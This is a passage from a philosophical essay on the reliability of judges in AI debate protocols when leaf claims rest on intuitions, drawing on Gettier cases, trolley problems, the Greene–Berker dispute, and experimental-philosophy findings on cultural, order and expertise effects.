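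Even a few such departures can cause many mistakes. Let d be the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner may have to make when every verdict follows v*. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct problems in which k wrong verdicts cause any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. They also give a strategy that makes at most 16kd mistakes on average for any problem of this kind. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the supposedly correct answer after each guess, k wrong answers lead to only about k mistakes, plus terms that matter less as k grows. The learner in a debate can end up with an error rate several times the judge's, and the learner's rate may never fall to the judge's.

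In this result, a verdict is wrong if it differs from v*. If v* contains a mistaken intuition that everyone shares, a judge who follows it makes no errors by this definition. To apply the result to the footbridge case, someone would first have to say what an ideal judge would answer and explain how they knew.

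## What a judge can and cannot check about an intuition

Strong feelings about killing make it hard to see what a judge could check in a leaf claim about the footbridge. The theory of knowledge offers a less emotional example. Philosophers have often defined knowledge as justified true belief, meaning that you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have good reason to believe it. Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* described people who meet all three conditions and yet don't seem to have knowledge.

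In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, which he has not counted. His conclusion is true and he has strong evidence for it, but Gettier thinks Smith clearly does not know it.

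Suppose the root question is whether knowledge is justified true belief, and the debate has narrowed to the claim "Smith does not know", which Alice defends and Bob disputes. The judge, or researchers helping the judge, might try to check six things: whether the judge has the intuition that Smith does not know, whether the debaters have described the case fully and consistently, whether the claim conflicts with the theory, whether the judge's intuition stays the same when the case is reworded, whether other people share the intuition, and whether the claim is true.

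### Checking the reaction and the case

The judge can report having the reaction, but a verdict is not quite the same as a reaction. Brian Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, adopts George Bealer's account of intuitions as intellectual seemings, which can differ from beliefs. Gottlob Frege's Axiom V seems true although we know it is false, and 643 × 721 = 463,603 is true but doesn't seem true or false to most people. A judge who has to vote on the Smith case might therefore vote against their reaction, or guess without having one. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking how the case seems as well as what the verdict should be, and by accepting "neither" as an answer. If the judge is a model, they would have to compare its answers with people's. These checks would establish a fact about the judge, which bears on the root question only if seemings are evidence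 about knowledge.

Whether the case is consistent depends partly on what "justified" means. Gettier assumes that a justified belief can be false, as Smith's belief that Jones will get the job is. The lecture notes *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"* point out that the classical conception of knowledge left no room for justified false beliefs, because it required deduction from self-evident premises. Gettier also assumes that if you are justified in believing one thing and correctly deduce another from it, you are justified in believing the second. A judge who rejects either assumption should conclude that Smith has no justified true belief, and that his case is therefore not evidence about whether such beliefs amount to knowledge.

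A consistent story can still have gaps. Smith bases his belief on the coins in Jones's pocket, but the story doesn't say that he has no other basis. If the president had also mentioned, truthfully, that the successful candidate had ten coins on him, Smith would know after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Intuition* reports that Timothy Williamson found Gettier's argument surprisingly difficult to formalise, and gaps of this kind are one reason. Debate should be good at finding them, because Bob gains by pointing out a reading on which Smith knows. Alice can then add a sentence to exclude that reading.

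Judges may also fill gaps in a case without saying so. Someone who says it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge may be assuming that his body would not really stop the trolley. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues asked participants about such real-world expectations. Greene's *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), circulated as a work in progress, reports that accounting for these expectations reduced the difference between ratings of the switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%. So researchers can at least check whether a verdict is about the case as the debaters wrote it.

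The conflict with the theory is the part of the leaf claim that most resembles the check on 15. *Is Knowledge Justified True Belief?* argues from two premises. The first is that if knowledge is justified true belief, then Smith, the person in Gettier's case, knows. The second is that Smith does not know. It follows that knowledge is not justified true belief. A judge can verify the first premise step by step, by confirming that Smith has a belief in the story, that it is true, and that it is justified. Bob's best chance of resisting this premise is to deny the justification, as at least one philosopher has done. The conflict with act utilitarianism is harder to establish, because the theory permits the push only if pushing maximises well-being, and Bob can argue that a society in which people push strangers off bridges would be worse for everyone. Even a confirmed conflict shows only that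 the theory and the verdict can't both be true, so the judge still has to decide which one to give up.

To test for the effects of wording, researchers can give different groups of people different versions of the same case. If the versions mean the same thing and the groups disagree, some answers must be wrong, provided there is a right answer. But it can be hard to tell whether two versions describe the same case. Changing Smith's name obviously doesn't affect whether he knows, but it is less obvious whether pushing a man with a pole is morally the same as pushing him by hand. Weatherson cites Peter Unger's argument that people react differently to cases of suffering that differ only in how conspicuous the suffering is, and that we should distrust these reactions because conspicuousness doesn't matter morally. That argument itself depends on a moral judgement about conspicuousness. Even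 a reaction that stays the same in every version could still be wrong.

Surveys can establish how many people share an intuition. Weatherson mentions early survey work in which not everyone shared Gettier's intuition, but he was unsure what to conclude, since people who disagree about Smith may mean something different by "know". If most people agreed with the judge, the debaters could predict how other judges are likely to answer and rule out that this judge is eccentric, but the agreement would be weak evidence that the intuition is true. Weatherson's starkest example is slavery, which seemed morally acceptable to many people for thousands of years.

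The judge can't learn from these five checks whether Smith knows. To settle the leaf claim the way factoring settled the claim about 15, the judge would need to check the sixth thing, whether the verdict is true, without relying on the same reaction.

### Calibrating an intuition

Robert Cummins, whose argument Weatherson discusses, thinks we should not trust intuitions as evidence because we have no independent way to check them. People had reason to believe what Galileo's telescope showed of the moon because they could also point it at distant mountains on Earth, then walk to the mountains and compare. We cannot examine knowledge directly to see whether our intuitions about it are accurate.

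Ernest Sosa replied that the same argument would discredit perception. We can't check our senses as a whole without relying on them, yet few people conclude that they should stop trusting their eyes. Weatherson grants some of this but argues that we can check one sense against another, such as sight against touch or hearing against sight, whereas intuitions are hard to divide into kinds that we could check against each other.

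Some intuitions can be checked by other means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experienced nurses who see at once that an infant has sepsis, and chess players who see that a move is good. A blood test can confirm the nurse's intuition, and the rest of the game can count for or against the player's. Probability theory can also show that an intuition is wrong. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people judged it more likely that two claims were both true than that a particular one of them was, but the probability of both can't be higher than the probability of either one.

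Researchers could use such questions to select judges whose intuitions about probability are accurate. But they would then have to assume that this accuracy extends to the judges' intuitions about Smith. Buhl and colleagues were wary of a similar assumption when they considered testing judges on mathematics, and in Smith's case nobody could later discover that the assumption had failed.

### What kind of evidence a reaction could be

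If nobody can check the intuition independently, the judge needs another reason to rely on it, and philosophers disagree about what that reason is.

Bealer treats intuitions as basic evidence, so a person can rely on them without first deriving their reliability from something else. Joel Pust's *Intuitions, philosophical appeals to* (2017) describes the general position that intuitions differ from perceptions but philosophers may justifiably treat them as a foundation for their inquiries. On this view, the debate about Smith can properly end with an intuition. If it seems to the judge, after careful thought, that Smith doesn't know, the judge has some reason to believe that he doesn't, and the debaters don't owe any further argument. Nor can the judge replace the intuition by looking up definitions. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition [Addendum]* points out that most intuitions are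 not about words, and that many cannot be turned into truths of logic by substituting synonyms.

Frege's axiom also seemed true but was false, so basic evidence can mislead. A judge who follows Bealer should therefore still ask whether anything in the debate gives a specific reason for doubt. This makes the leaf claim a default that Bob can overturn. It leaves open how strong the default is, which a judge would need to know to set a probability for the estimator in a protocol such as prover-estimator debate.

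In *Armchair philosophy, metaphysical modality and counterfactual thinking*, Williamson (2005) doubts that the judge needs a special faculty of intuition. He argues that we judge Gettier's case with the same ability we use for ordinary questions about what would have happened if things had been different, as when someone says "if I had left ten minutes later, I would have missed the train." He also holds that the evidence against the theory is the fact that a person in Smith's position would not know, rather than the psychological fact that the judge is inclined to say so.

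On Williamson's account, the judge should answer "Does Smith know?", because that question bears on the theory. "Does it seem to you that Smith knows?" has a ground truth of a kind, but the answer describes the judge. The account also suggests a way to partly calibrate the judge, since everyday judgements about what would have happened can turn out right or wrong. Still, the Gettier verdict requires more than imagining what would happen. People can agree on every event in Smith's story and still disagree over whether his belief is knowledge. If two judges disagree, each will cite what they take to be a fact about Smith, and Williamson's account gives them no neutral procedure for finding out which of them has the evidence and which has made a mistake.

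### When a theory may overrule the verdict

Weatherson accepts that Smith doesn't seem to know, but argues that Smith may know anyway. He compares philosophical theories by four criteria: a theory should conflict with as few intuitions as possible, especially strong ones; it should not have too many unacceptable theoretical consequences; it should pick out something theoretically significant; and it should be simple. On the first criterion, Gettier cases count against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief, but Weatherson thinks the theory may do better than its rivals on the other three and might be the best overall.

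People have often reversed their classifications in this way. They once counted whales as fish because whales live in water, and denied that the sun was a star. Weatherson argues that one could correct both mistakes without learning anything new about whales or the sun, just by learning what most fish or most stars have in common. This showed that the similarity people had relied on was not the important one. He thinks the intuition about Smith might be a mistake of the same kind.

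He adds that philosophers are inconsistent in how they treat conflicts with intuition. In the theory of knowledge, they usually drop a theory as soon as it conflicts with an intuition. In ethics, utilitarians admit that it seems wrong to punish an innocent person, and many other philosophers treat this as a serious problem for utilitarianism but not an immediate refutation.

If Weatherson is right, a judge could be certain about how Smith's case seems and still not know how to answer the root question. The judge would have to weigh the case against the number of other cases the theory gets right, the theory's simplicity, and the faults of its rivals. By the time the debate has narrowed to the leaf claim, the judge no longer sees any of these. This did no harm in the prime example, because one false count was enough to refute Alice's total. Here, much of the evidence is in the other branches.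 Alice and Bob could bring it back by arguing about whether the counterexample is strong enough to defeat the theory, but the leaf claim would then be a comparison of whole theories and no longer small.

An intuition can count less against a theory if we can explain why the intuition is mistaken. Gilbert Ryle held that scratching your head is neither voluntary nor involuntary, since people would find it odd to call it either. Paul Grice explained that it sounds odd because we usually ask whether an act was voluntary only when something about it is suspect. We can therefore learn from experience that the word sounds odd, and mistake this for evidence that it doesn't apply. Weatherson thinks Grice's account is better because it relies on a theory of conversation that we need for other reasons, and gives a simpler account of what "voluntary" means. Bob could look for a similar explanation of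 the reaction to Smith, and a judge who wants to hear it should let the debate continue past the reaction.

### One more round

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch object to the debate about Smith for a different reason. They deny that philosophers rest their case on intuitions. Deutsch distinguishes whether a counterexample is genuine from whether it is intuitive, and thinks philosophers answer the first question by giving arguments. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* offers some support for this. Immediately after writing that Smith clearly doesn't know, Gettier explains why. The conclusion is true because of the coins in Smith's pocket, but Smith doesn't know how many coins he has, and he bases his belief on the coins in the pocket of a man he wrongly expects to get the job.

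If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, the debate stopped too early. Alice should have had another round, in which she could split the leaf claim into three parts:

1. The coins in Smith's own pocket make his conclusion true.
2. He believes it because of the coins in Jones's pocket.
3. Nobody knows a conclusion if they reached it from a false belief and it is true only for some unrelated reason.

The judge can check the first two parts against the story, so Bob has no good reason to dispute them. The extra round has separated these from the third part, a general principle that the story doesn't settle, and the debate continues there. Bob asks what supports the principle. He might offer a case of his own, of a kind that epistemologists discuss. A waiter counts 31 guests and concludes that 40 chairs will be enough, but he has miscounted and there are only 30 guests. His conclusion follows from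 a false belief, yet he seems to know it. Alice answers that the 30 guests who are there explain both his count and the truth of his conclusion, so the two are related. Bob asks how closely related they have to be, and Alice will probably describe another case.

The debaters are now testing the principle against intuitions about cases again. *Knowledge, Noise, and Curve-fitting* makes a similar point about epistemology in general. Epistemologists after Gettier have expected theories of knowledge to fit the verdicts on cases closely, and the principles they cite may get much of their support from such verdicts. The exchange about the waiter is still useful because it showed that "inferred from a false belief" was too broad, which a judge who saw only Smith's case could not have learned. But it did not end with a claim the judge could check without relying on an intuition.

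A judge may also make up reasons for an intuition after having it. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Peter Singer describes research in which Jonathan Haidt and colleagues told people about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who slept together. Most people immediately said it was wrong. They mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, then remembered that the couple had used two forms of birth control, or they suggested that the siblings might suffer, though the story rules this out. When they ran out of reasons, many said they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. A debater trained to persuade would have an incentive to give better reasons to a judge who reacted this way. The judge might then feel that an argument had settled the matter, even though the verdict hadn't depended on one.

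### Attacking where the reaction came from

A debater who can't change the judge's reaction can try to discredit its source. In the footbridge case, Bob might argue that evolution left us with an aversion to pushing people, and that the aversion is no guide to right and wrong. If this worked, the debate would move from "this seems wrong" to claims about psychology and biology, which experiments can test.

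Singer and Greene have both argued along these lines. For most of our evolutionary history, Singer writes, people lived in small groups and could hurt each other only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, or with a stick or stone. We evolved quick emotional responses to violence of this kind, but not to switches that redirect trolleys. Greene's brain-imaging studies found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered "personal" harms such as pushing than when they considered impersonal ones. Greene concluded that two processes compete in our judgements. An emotional one typically leads us to reject the push, and a more deliberate one typically leads us to count lives. (The 2005 article also relied on early evidence that people who approve of pushing take longer to decide. Greene later accepted that a further analysis removed the support those timings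 seemed to give, though he cites a 2008 study in which a distracting task slowed only the life-counting judgements.)

Selim Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, considers several arguments from these findings for distrusting the reaction. The fact that emotion produces the reaction is not enough, because emotions might be a good way of noticing moral facts. Calling it a mental shortcut is not enough either. We know that people's shortcuts in probability cause errors because we know the right answers, but in ethics the two sides disagree about the right answers. An evolutionary origin doesn't single out the reaction to pushing, since evolution presumably also shaped our tendency to count lives and our ability to do mathematics and science.

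Berker thinks the better argument is that the reaction responds to something morally irrelevant. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether someone killed in a way that was possible a million years ago or in a way that became possible only recently. The best evidence for this argument is in Greene's 2010 notes. He and his colleagues described a different version of the footbridge case to each of four groups of people and asked whether the act was morally acceptable.

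| How the man falls onto the track | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch some distance away | 63% |

People's judgements about these cases depend on whether you move the man with the force of your own muscles, which Greene calls personal force. Touching him or standing near him seems to make little difference. Greene then adds the premise that personal force is irrelevant to whether the act is acceptable, and concludes that these judgements are at least somewhat unreliable.

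Berker replies that the premise that personal force doesn't matter morally is itself a moral intuition, and no scan or survey shows that it is true. Once we accept it, we can criticise any judgement that depends on personal force, whether the judgement comes from emotion or calculation and whatever its evolutionary history. Berker therefore concludes that the argument doesn't depend on the neuroscience.

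Greene agrees about the premise but not about what follows from it. He compares his argument to research on juries in capital cases. If studies show that a defendant's race affects the verdict, we still need the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, which no study supports, to conclude that the verdicts are unfair. He says it would be absurd to conclude that the studies contributed nothing. He adds that nearly everyone accepts that personal force is irrelevant, whatever moral theory they favour, so he isn't assuming what he set out to prove.

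Bob's attack makes part of the dispute checkable, because the judge can look at the experiment to see whether personal force affects people's answers. The rest becomes a new leaf claim, "personal force is morally irrelevant", which the judge has to decide by intuition. This can still be an improvement, since people who disagree about the push may agree about personal force. Berker himself writes that no reasonable philosopher would think it matters whether someone does harm with their bare hands or from a distance.

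Berker disputes that so crude a distinction explains the reaction. Greene first distinguished the cases by whether the agent starts a new threat that seriously injures a particular person. Berker cites a counterexample by Frances Kamm. Five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley, and you can save them only by spinning it, which will crush a bystander. Spinning it meets all of Greene's conditions, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. Greene has since replaced that description with one based on personal force, and Berker doubts that this one is complete either. He suggests testing whether people would object just as much to forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint. The more accurately someone describes what the reaction responds to, the less obvious it may be that the feature is irrelevant. For example, "starting a new threat to someone who was safe" is much harder to dismiss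 than "up close".

Alice can therefore reply that her reaction also depends on whether the victim's death is a means of saving the others or a side effect. Greene reports that people's judgements do depend on this distinction, which many philosophers consider highly relevant. Bob can answer with a case that Singer describes, in which a switch sends the trolley around a loop, where a large stranger's body stops it before it reaches the five. The stranger's death is a means here too, yet most people think it is right to throw the switch.

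Even if personal force is irrelevant, the experiment doesn't show which reaction is mistaken. *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (Dale and Gawronski, 2022) points out that people might be too sensitive to force when they picture the push, or not sensitive enough to killing when they picture the switch. Bob wants the judge to trust the reaction to the switch, but Alice can use the same data to argue for trusting the reaction to the push.

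The data give a lower limit on how often people are wrong. Suppose that each case has a right answer, and that personal force, the only difference between the hands case and the nearby trapdoor case, doesn't change it. If the act is permissible, 69% of the answers about the hands and 41% of those about the trapdoor were wrong, an average of 55%. If it is impermissible, 31% and 59% were wrong, an average of 45%. Either way, at least 45% of the answers were wrong. Without the premise about personal force, the majority could have been right in both cases, and the minimum would be 36%. Wei Dai had asked how anyone could estimate the human error rate without ground truth. Disagreement sets a minimum, and a shared moral premise can raise it, but neither can set the maximum that Irving's protocol needs.

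Greene argues that the reaction to the push is the mistaken one because he thinks automatic responses are useful for problems that our genes, culture or experience have prepared us for, while deliberate reasoning is better for unfamiliar problems such as trolley cases. Dale and Gawronski challenge the psychology behind this. The usual dilemmas don't distinguish people who would throw the switch to save five but not to save one from people who would throw it in either case. Researchers count both groups' answers as utilitarian, though only the first group is paying attention to the number of lives. Dale and Gawronski favour a method that varies the benefits and the relevant moral rules separately, and they argue that its results count against Greene's theory.

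Experiments can settle that part of the disagreement, but they cannot by themselves show that deliberate reasoning gives truer answers about unfamiliar moral problems, because someone would have to know the true answers to check.

Berker does allow psychology an indirect role. Suppose the brain area that is active when people make a certain logical error is also active when they have a certain moral intuition. He would not discard the intuition on this evidence alone, but he would look for the same error in it. If he found it, the error would be the reason to reject the intuition. He compares the brain scan to a friend who suggests which theorem to use in a proof. The hint may be essential for finding the proof, but it is not part of the proof. Bob could likewise use evidence about a reaction's origin to find an objection that the judge can then assess on its merits.

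### Whether the moral claim has a right answer

The check on 15 was decisive partly because the leaf claim had a right answer. Whether "it is wrong to push him" has a right answer depends on what moral claims are, which is a question in metaethics.

According to moral realists, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the claim about pushing can be true or false in the same sense as the claim about 15, and every judge could be wrong about it. Realism doesn't help the judge find out whether the claim is true, and it may even make the judge's position worse. Berker describes an argument by Sharon Street that our value judgements would be unjustified if certain realist views were true, since our ancestors' judgements could have helped them survive and reproduce without being accurate. Richard Joyce concludes more broadly that all our moral judgements are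 unjustified. Berker rejects both arguments. If either succeeded, it would count equally against Bob's judgement that saving more lives is better and Alice's reaction to the push, so neither debater could use it to win.

Other philosophers hold that moral truth depends on the attitudes people would have under better conditions. On a simple version of this view, pushing the man is wrong if people would disapprove of it once they knew the relevant facts, had thought clearly about them and were free of bias. The claim again has a right answer, and a judge who is tired, misinformed or inconsistent could get it wrong.

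This view makes the leaf claim easier to investigate than realism does, because the right answer depends partly on how people would respond under better conditions, and researchers can approximate those conditions. They could give judges more information and a month to think, then check whether the footbridge reaction remains. Irving's proposal to compare ordinary answers with those of better-resourced teams would then make more sense for ethics, since answers given under better conditions would be closer to the truth by definition. But someone has to say which conditions are better. Alice and Bob will disagree about whether an ideal judge should feel sympathy for the man on the bridge or set such feelings aside, for much the same reasons that they disagree about the push. It would also matter whether listening to two skilled debaters brings a judge closer to the ideal conditions or takes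 them further away.

People might also reach different conclusions under equally good conditions. Singer raises a related problem for John Rawls, who came to describe principles of justice as something we construct from our conception of ourselves and our relation to society. People with different conceptions could construct different principles, and nobody could then call one set true and the other false. If this applies to the footbridge case, whether it is wrong to push him may have one right answer for the judge's society and another elsewhere. The debate could then settle the root question only for people who share the judge's standards, and the debaters would have to say who those people are.

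If moral claims are neither objectively true nor fixed by idealised attitudes, the consequences depend on which other view is correct. Error theorists think that people who make moral claims are trying to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. The claim that pushing is wrong would then be false, but so would the claim that torture is wrong, so Alice would lose every debate in which she called something wrong, whatever the details of the case. Expressivists think that someone who calls the push wrong is mainly expressing disapproval of it. Many expressivists still call moral claims true, but they do so to endorse the claims, not to report a fact that researchers could use to score the judge. If 80% of people disapprove of the push, that doesn't show that the other 20% have made an error.

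A judge in that position could still catch Alice contradicting herself or misdescribing the case, or point out that the disapproval depends on something nobody thinks is important. Greene seems to have had this kind of criticism in mind. His dissertation, *The Terrible, Horrible, No Good, Very Bad Truth About Morality*, concludes that moral realism is false, but he also proposes a utilitarian framework for discussing public moral questions without it. On such a view, to be useful in an argument, his premise that personal force is irrelevant would have to be something that both debaters and the judge were unwilling to give up, but it would not have to describe a moral fact.

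## Experiments on how stable and how shared intuitions are

Researchers can study how people respond to the claim "it is wrong to push him" without settling what kind of claim it is. For about 25 years they have given philosophers' thought experiments to large numbers of people and compared the answers. Some experiments compare groups, such as speakers of different languages. Others vary the wording of a case or the cases people see before it.

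Such results can show that a judge is unreliable, because contradictory replies to a question with a right answer can't all be correct. But a stable or widely shared reply may still be wrong, so consistency and agreement don't prove that a judge is reliable.

### Gettier cases in different countries

In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich gave students at Rutgers University a case like Gettier's. A man believes that his friend Jill drives an American car, because she has driven a Buick for years. He doesn't know that a thief has taken the Buick, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether he really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

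| Students' background | Number of students | Share who answered "only believes" |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 66 | 74% |
| East Asian | 23 | 43% |
| South Asian | 23 | 39% |

If these figures were typical, the choice of judge could decide a debate about whether knowledge is justified true belief. But the two Asian groups were very small. When 43% of 23 people give an answer, the share in the wider population could easily be anywhere from 25% to 60%. *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, in which Kim and Yuan (2015) found no evidence of a cultural difference. John Turri gave one of the 2001 cases to 27 people in India, in stages instead of all at once, and 85% of them denied that the person in the case knew.

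In *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015), Machery, Stich and colleagues ran a larger test in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, using English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one case, Paul Jones is worried because his wife Mary hasn't come home. He phones a hospital and learns that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. That patient is a different woman with the same name, but Paul's wife happens to be in another hospital after a heart attack. So Paul believes, correctly and with good reason, that his wife is in hospital.

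Participants read two Gettier cases, a clear case of knowledge, and a case of justified but false belief. After each case, they answered whether the person knows or doesn't know. They then chose between saying that the person knows and saying that the person feels like they know but doesn't actually know.

On the second question, between 65% and 95% of participants denied knowledge, depending on the country and the Gettier case, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. With only 37 Brazilians and 40 Bengali speakers, the study could have missed a moderate difference. On the first question, the Bengali speakers differed from the other groups, with only 32.5% to 37.5% denying knowledge. Machery and colleagues suspect that this is because *jáná*, the usual Bengali translation of "know", doesn't always distinguish knowing from believing.

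The form of the question therefore mattered more than the country. Among the Bengali speakers, the second question raised the share who denied knowledge by at least 27 percentage points, although the story and the people were the same. A debater who could choose the question could probably win on either side before a Bengali-speaking jury. Cross-examination might help, because the other debater could ask which sense of *jáná* the claim uses.

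Machery and colleagues also found that many people rejected Gettier's assumption that the beliefs in such stories are justified. Of the 409 participants who passed the basic checks, 164 didn't rate the beliefs as justified, so the main analysis excluded them and covered the other 245. This makes sense if the aim is to learn how people respond to justified true beliefs, and the results were similar with everyone included. But a debate can't exclude its judge, and a judge who thinks that Paul should have asked the hospital for more details may reach Gettier's verdict for a reason unrelated to his argument.

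The same researchers later studied the question at 24 sites in 23 countries, and some of them now describe a growing consensus that the reaction may be universal for at least some Gettier cases. Another international project, with 4,724 participants in 19 regions, also found the reaction, but the effect was moderate. Participants were 1.86 times more likely to say someone knows in an ordinary case of justified true belief than in a Gettier case.

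The restriction to some Gettier cases matters because, as Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman found, English speakers without training in philosophy credit people with knowledge in many cases where philosophers usually deny it. People are less willing to credit knowledge when the person's evidence only appears to be informative than when it really is. *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, by Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey, reports three experiments on this difference, and not all of the results fit an effect that is the same in the United States and India. Alice needs only one counterexample to the theory, so she should choose the Gettier case on which people agree most.

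Ernest Sosa, who defended intuitions against the calibration argument, offered another explanation for the differences that the 2001 study reported. People from different backgrounds may fill in a story's missing details differently, in which case they are answering different questions and don't disagree. Unlike a survey, a debate lets participants settle those details as they come up.

Agreement across countries makes it less likely that the judge's reaction is a local habit. Machery and colleagues suggest that the reaction may come from an innate way of thinking about knowledge, which they compare to the folk physics that people everywhere share. Folk physics is wrong about many things, such as whether a moving object needs a constant push to keep moving. If Weatherson is right that the reaction to Smith resembles the old habit of counting whales as fish, people in all 23 countries could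 be making the same mistake.

### Trolley cases in 42 countries

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, asked 70,000 people in ten languages about the switch case, the footbridge case, and the loop case that Singer describes. In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in the switch case, less acceptable in the loop case, and least acceptable in the footbridge case. But the share who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially from country to country.

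On these data, whether a debate is secure could depend on how the debaters word the leaf claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of people in one country accept throwing the switch and 55% accept the push, while in another country the figures are 65% and 35%. Both countries rank the cases the same way, so a judge from either would probably agree that pushing is less acceptable than throwing the switch. But if the leaf claim is "it is permissible to push him", a typical judge from the first country would accept it and one from the second would reject it.

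Alice may only need to show that pushing is less acceptable than throwing the switch, not that it is impermissible. Act utilitarianism implies that two acts with the same consequences are equally acceptable, so if the consequences are the same and pushing really is less acceptable, the theory is false. Her leaf claim is then a comparison of two cases instead of a verdict on one, and people in 42 countries agree on the comparison.

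Bob can argue that this agreement reflects a systematic error, which even 70,000 people could share. Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes explain the shared ranking better than cultural norms do. That explanation fits Greene's theory that people everywhere react against personal force, which he considers morally irrelevant, but it fits equally well with the view that people everywhere notice a real moral difference.

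### The order in which people read the cases

Debaters choose which cases to mention and in what order. If a judge's reaction to one case depends on which case came before it, skilled debaters will learn to exploit that.

Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, tested whether people's intuitions about a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer depend on what they have just read. In the thought experiment, a man's brain is changed so that his beliefs about the temperature are always correct, but he doesn't know about the change. One day he believes that it is 71 degrees, and it is. People who had just read about a clear case of knowledge were less willing to say that he knows it is 71 degrees, and people who had just read about a clear case of non-knowledge were more willing. Swain and colleagues concluded that philosophers should not treat such unstable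 intuitions as evidence.

For about a decade, philosophers cited this experiment as one of the main results against relying on intuitions. But *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed replications, and three further replications with large samples also did not confirm the predicted order effects. The experiment now gives little reason to think that Bob could change a judge's view of the temperature case by telling another story first.

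Order effects in moral cases have more support. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) cites earlier studies that found them in ordinary people. To test whether professional philosophers would be less susceptible, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave philosophers and two comparison groups pairs of scenarios in one order or the other. The scenarios tested three principles: that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect (the doctrine of double effect), that doing harm is worse than letting it happen, and that two equally careless people can deserve different amounts of blame if only one happens to cause harm.

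According to the summary in *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios* (Schwitzgebel, 2011), the order effects were about as large in philosophers as in the other participants. Philosophers with doctorates who specialised in ethics showed slightly larger effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 54% of philosophers who read the switch case first rated it and the push the same, a smaller share than among those who read about the push first. It seems that people who have just rejected the push are reluctant to approve of the switch, whereas people who have approved of the switch find it easier to reject the push afterwards.

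Later in the survey, the philosophers said whether they accepted the general principles. Of those who had read the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine of double effect, a higher share than in the other group. The order of the cases had changed their ratings, and their views about the principle had shifted to match. An extra round of debate in which the judge considers a principle instead of a reaction may therefore not correct the effect of the order.

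In the invented footbridge debate, Bob introduced the switch case only after Alice had presented the push. Judging by Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, this order would make a judge more likely to treat the two cases alike, as Bob wanted. He could hope the judge would approve of both, but the judge would be more likely to disapprove of both. An honest debater has no obvious way to prevent this order effect, because one case has to come first. One remedy would be to put the leaf claim to several judges, give half of them the cases in the opposite order, and treat a large difference between the halves as a reason not to rely on the verdict.

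### Whether philosophers make better judges

Philosophers have often objected that the public are the wrong people to survey about philosophical intuitions. Physicists don't survey the public about quantum mechanics, and on this view philosophers have better intuitions than other people about cases involving knowledge and morality because they have spent years thinking about such cases. If this is right, philosophers should judge debates that end in an intuition.

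Critics have asked what the expertise would consist of. Philosophers might have better concepts for classifying cases, know well-established theories, or just be practised at imagining hypothetical situations. Each of these could help, but chess players' intuitions improve because they lose games after bad moves, and philosophers have had no comparable feedback on their answers to the footbridge case.

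Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether expertise protects philosophers from influences they would regard as irrelevant, as it ought to. Their 2012 results are evidence that it doesn't. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions in which philosophers would do better, using trolley cases and a well-known puzzle about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the puzzle, participants compare a programme with a certain outcome to a gamble. One version describes the certain outcome as 200 people being saved, and the other describes the same outcome as 400 people dying.

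The wording and the order influenced the philosophers at least as much as they influenced academics from other fields. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case while they waited, didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among people who said they already knew such cases, had a stable opinion about them, or were experts on the issues in question.

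This is strong evidence against using philosophers to remove wording effects in cases like these, but weaker evidence about other things they might be good at. Philosophers may still be quicker to notice that a case is underdescribed or that an argument changes the meaning of a word, and debate judges need to do both. A short delay in a survey is also much less than the month of discussion a panel might have.

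Starmans and Friedman found striking differences between the Gettier intuitions of philosophers and those of academics in other disciplines. Defenders of expertise can say that philosophers have learned to see something others miss. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had suspected in 2001 that philosophy courses teach students to share their teachers' intuitions, or drive away students who don't. On either explanation, philosophers should agree with each other more than with outsiders.

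Philosophers also disagree with each other on many cases. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers a series of questions about such cases in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, and about 1,800 took part. The percentages count people who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and the rest were undecided or gave some other reply.

| Case | One answer | The other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch, killing one to save five? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
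| Footbridge: push the man to save five? | Yes, 22% | No, 56% |
| Experience machine: enter a simulation of a happier life? | Yes, 13% | No, 77% |
| Teletransporter: a machine destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Do you survive? | Yes, 35% | No, 40% |
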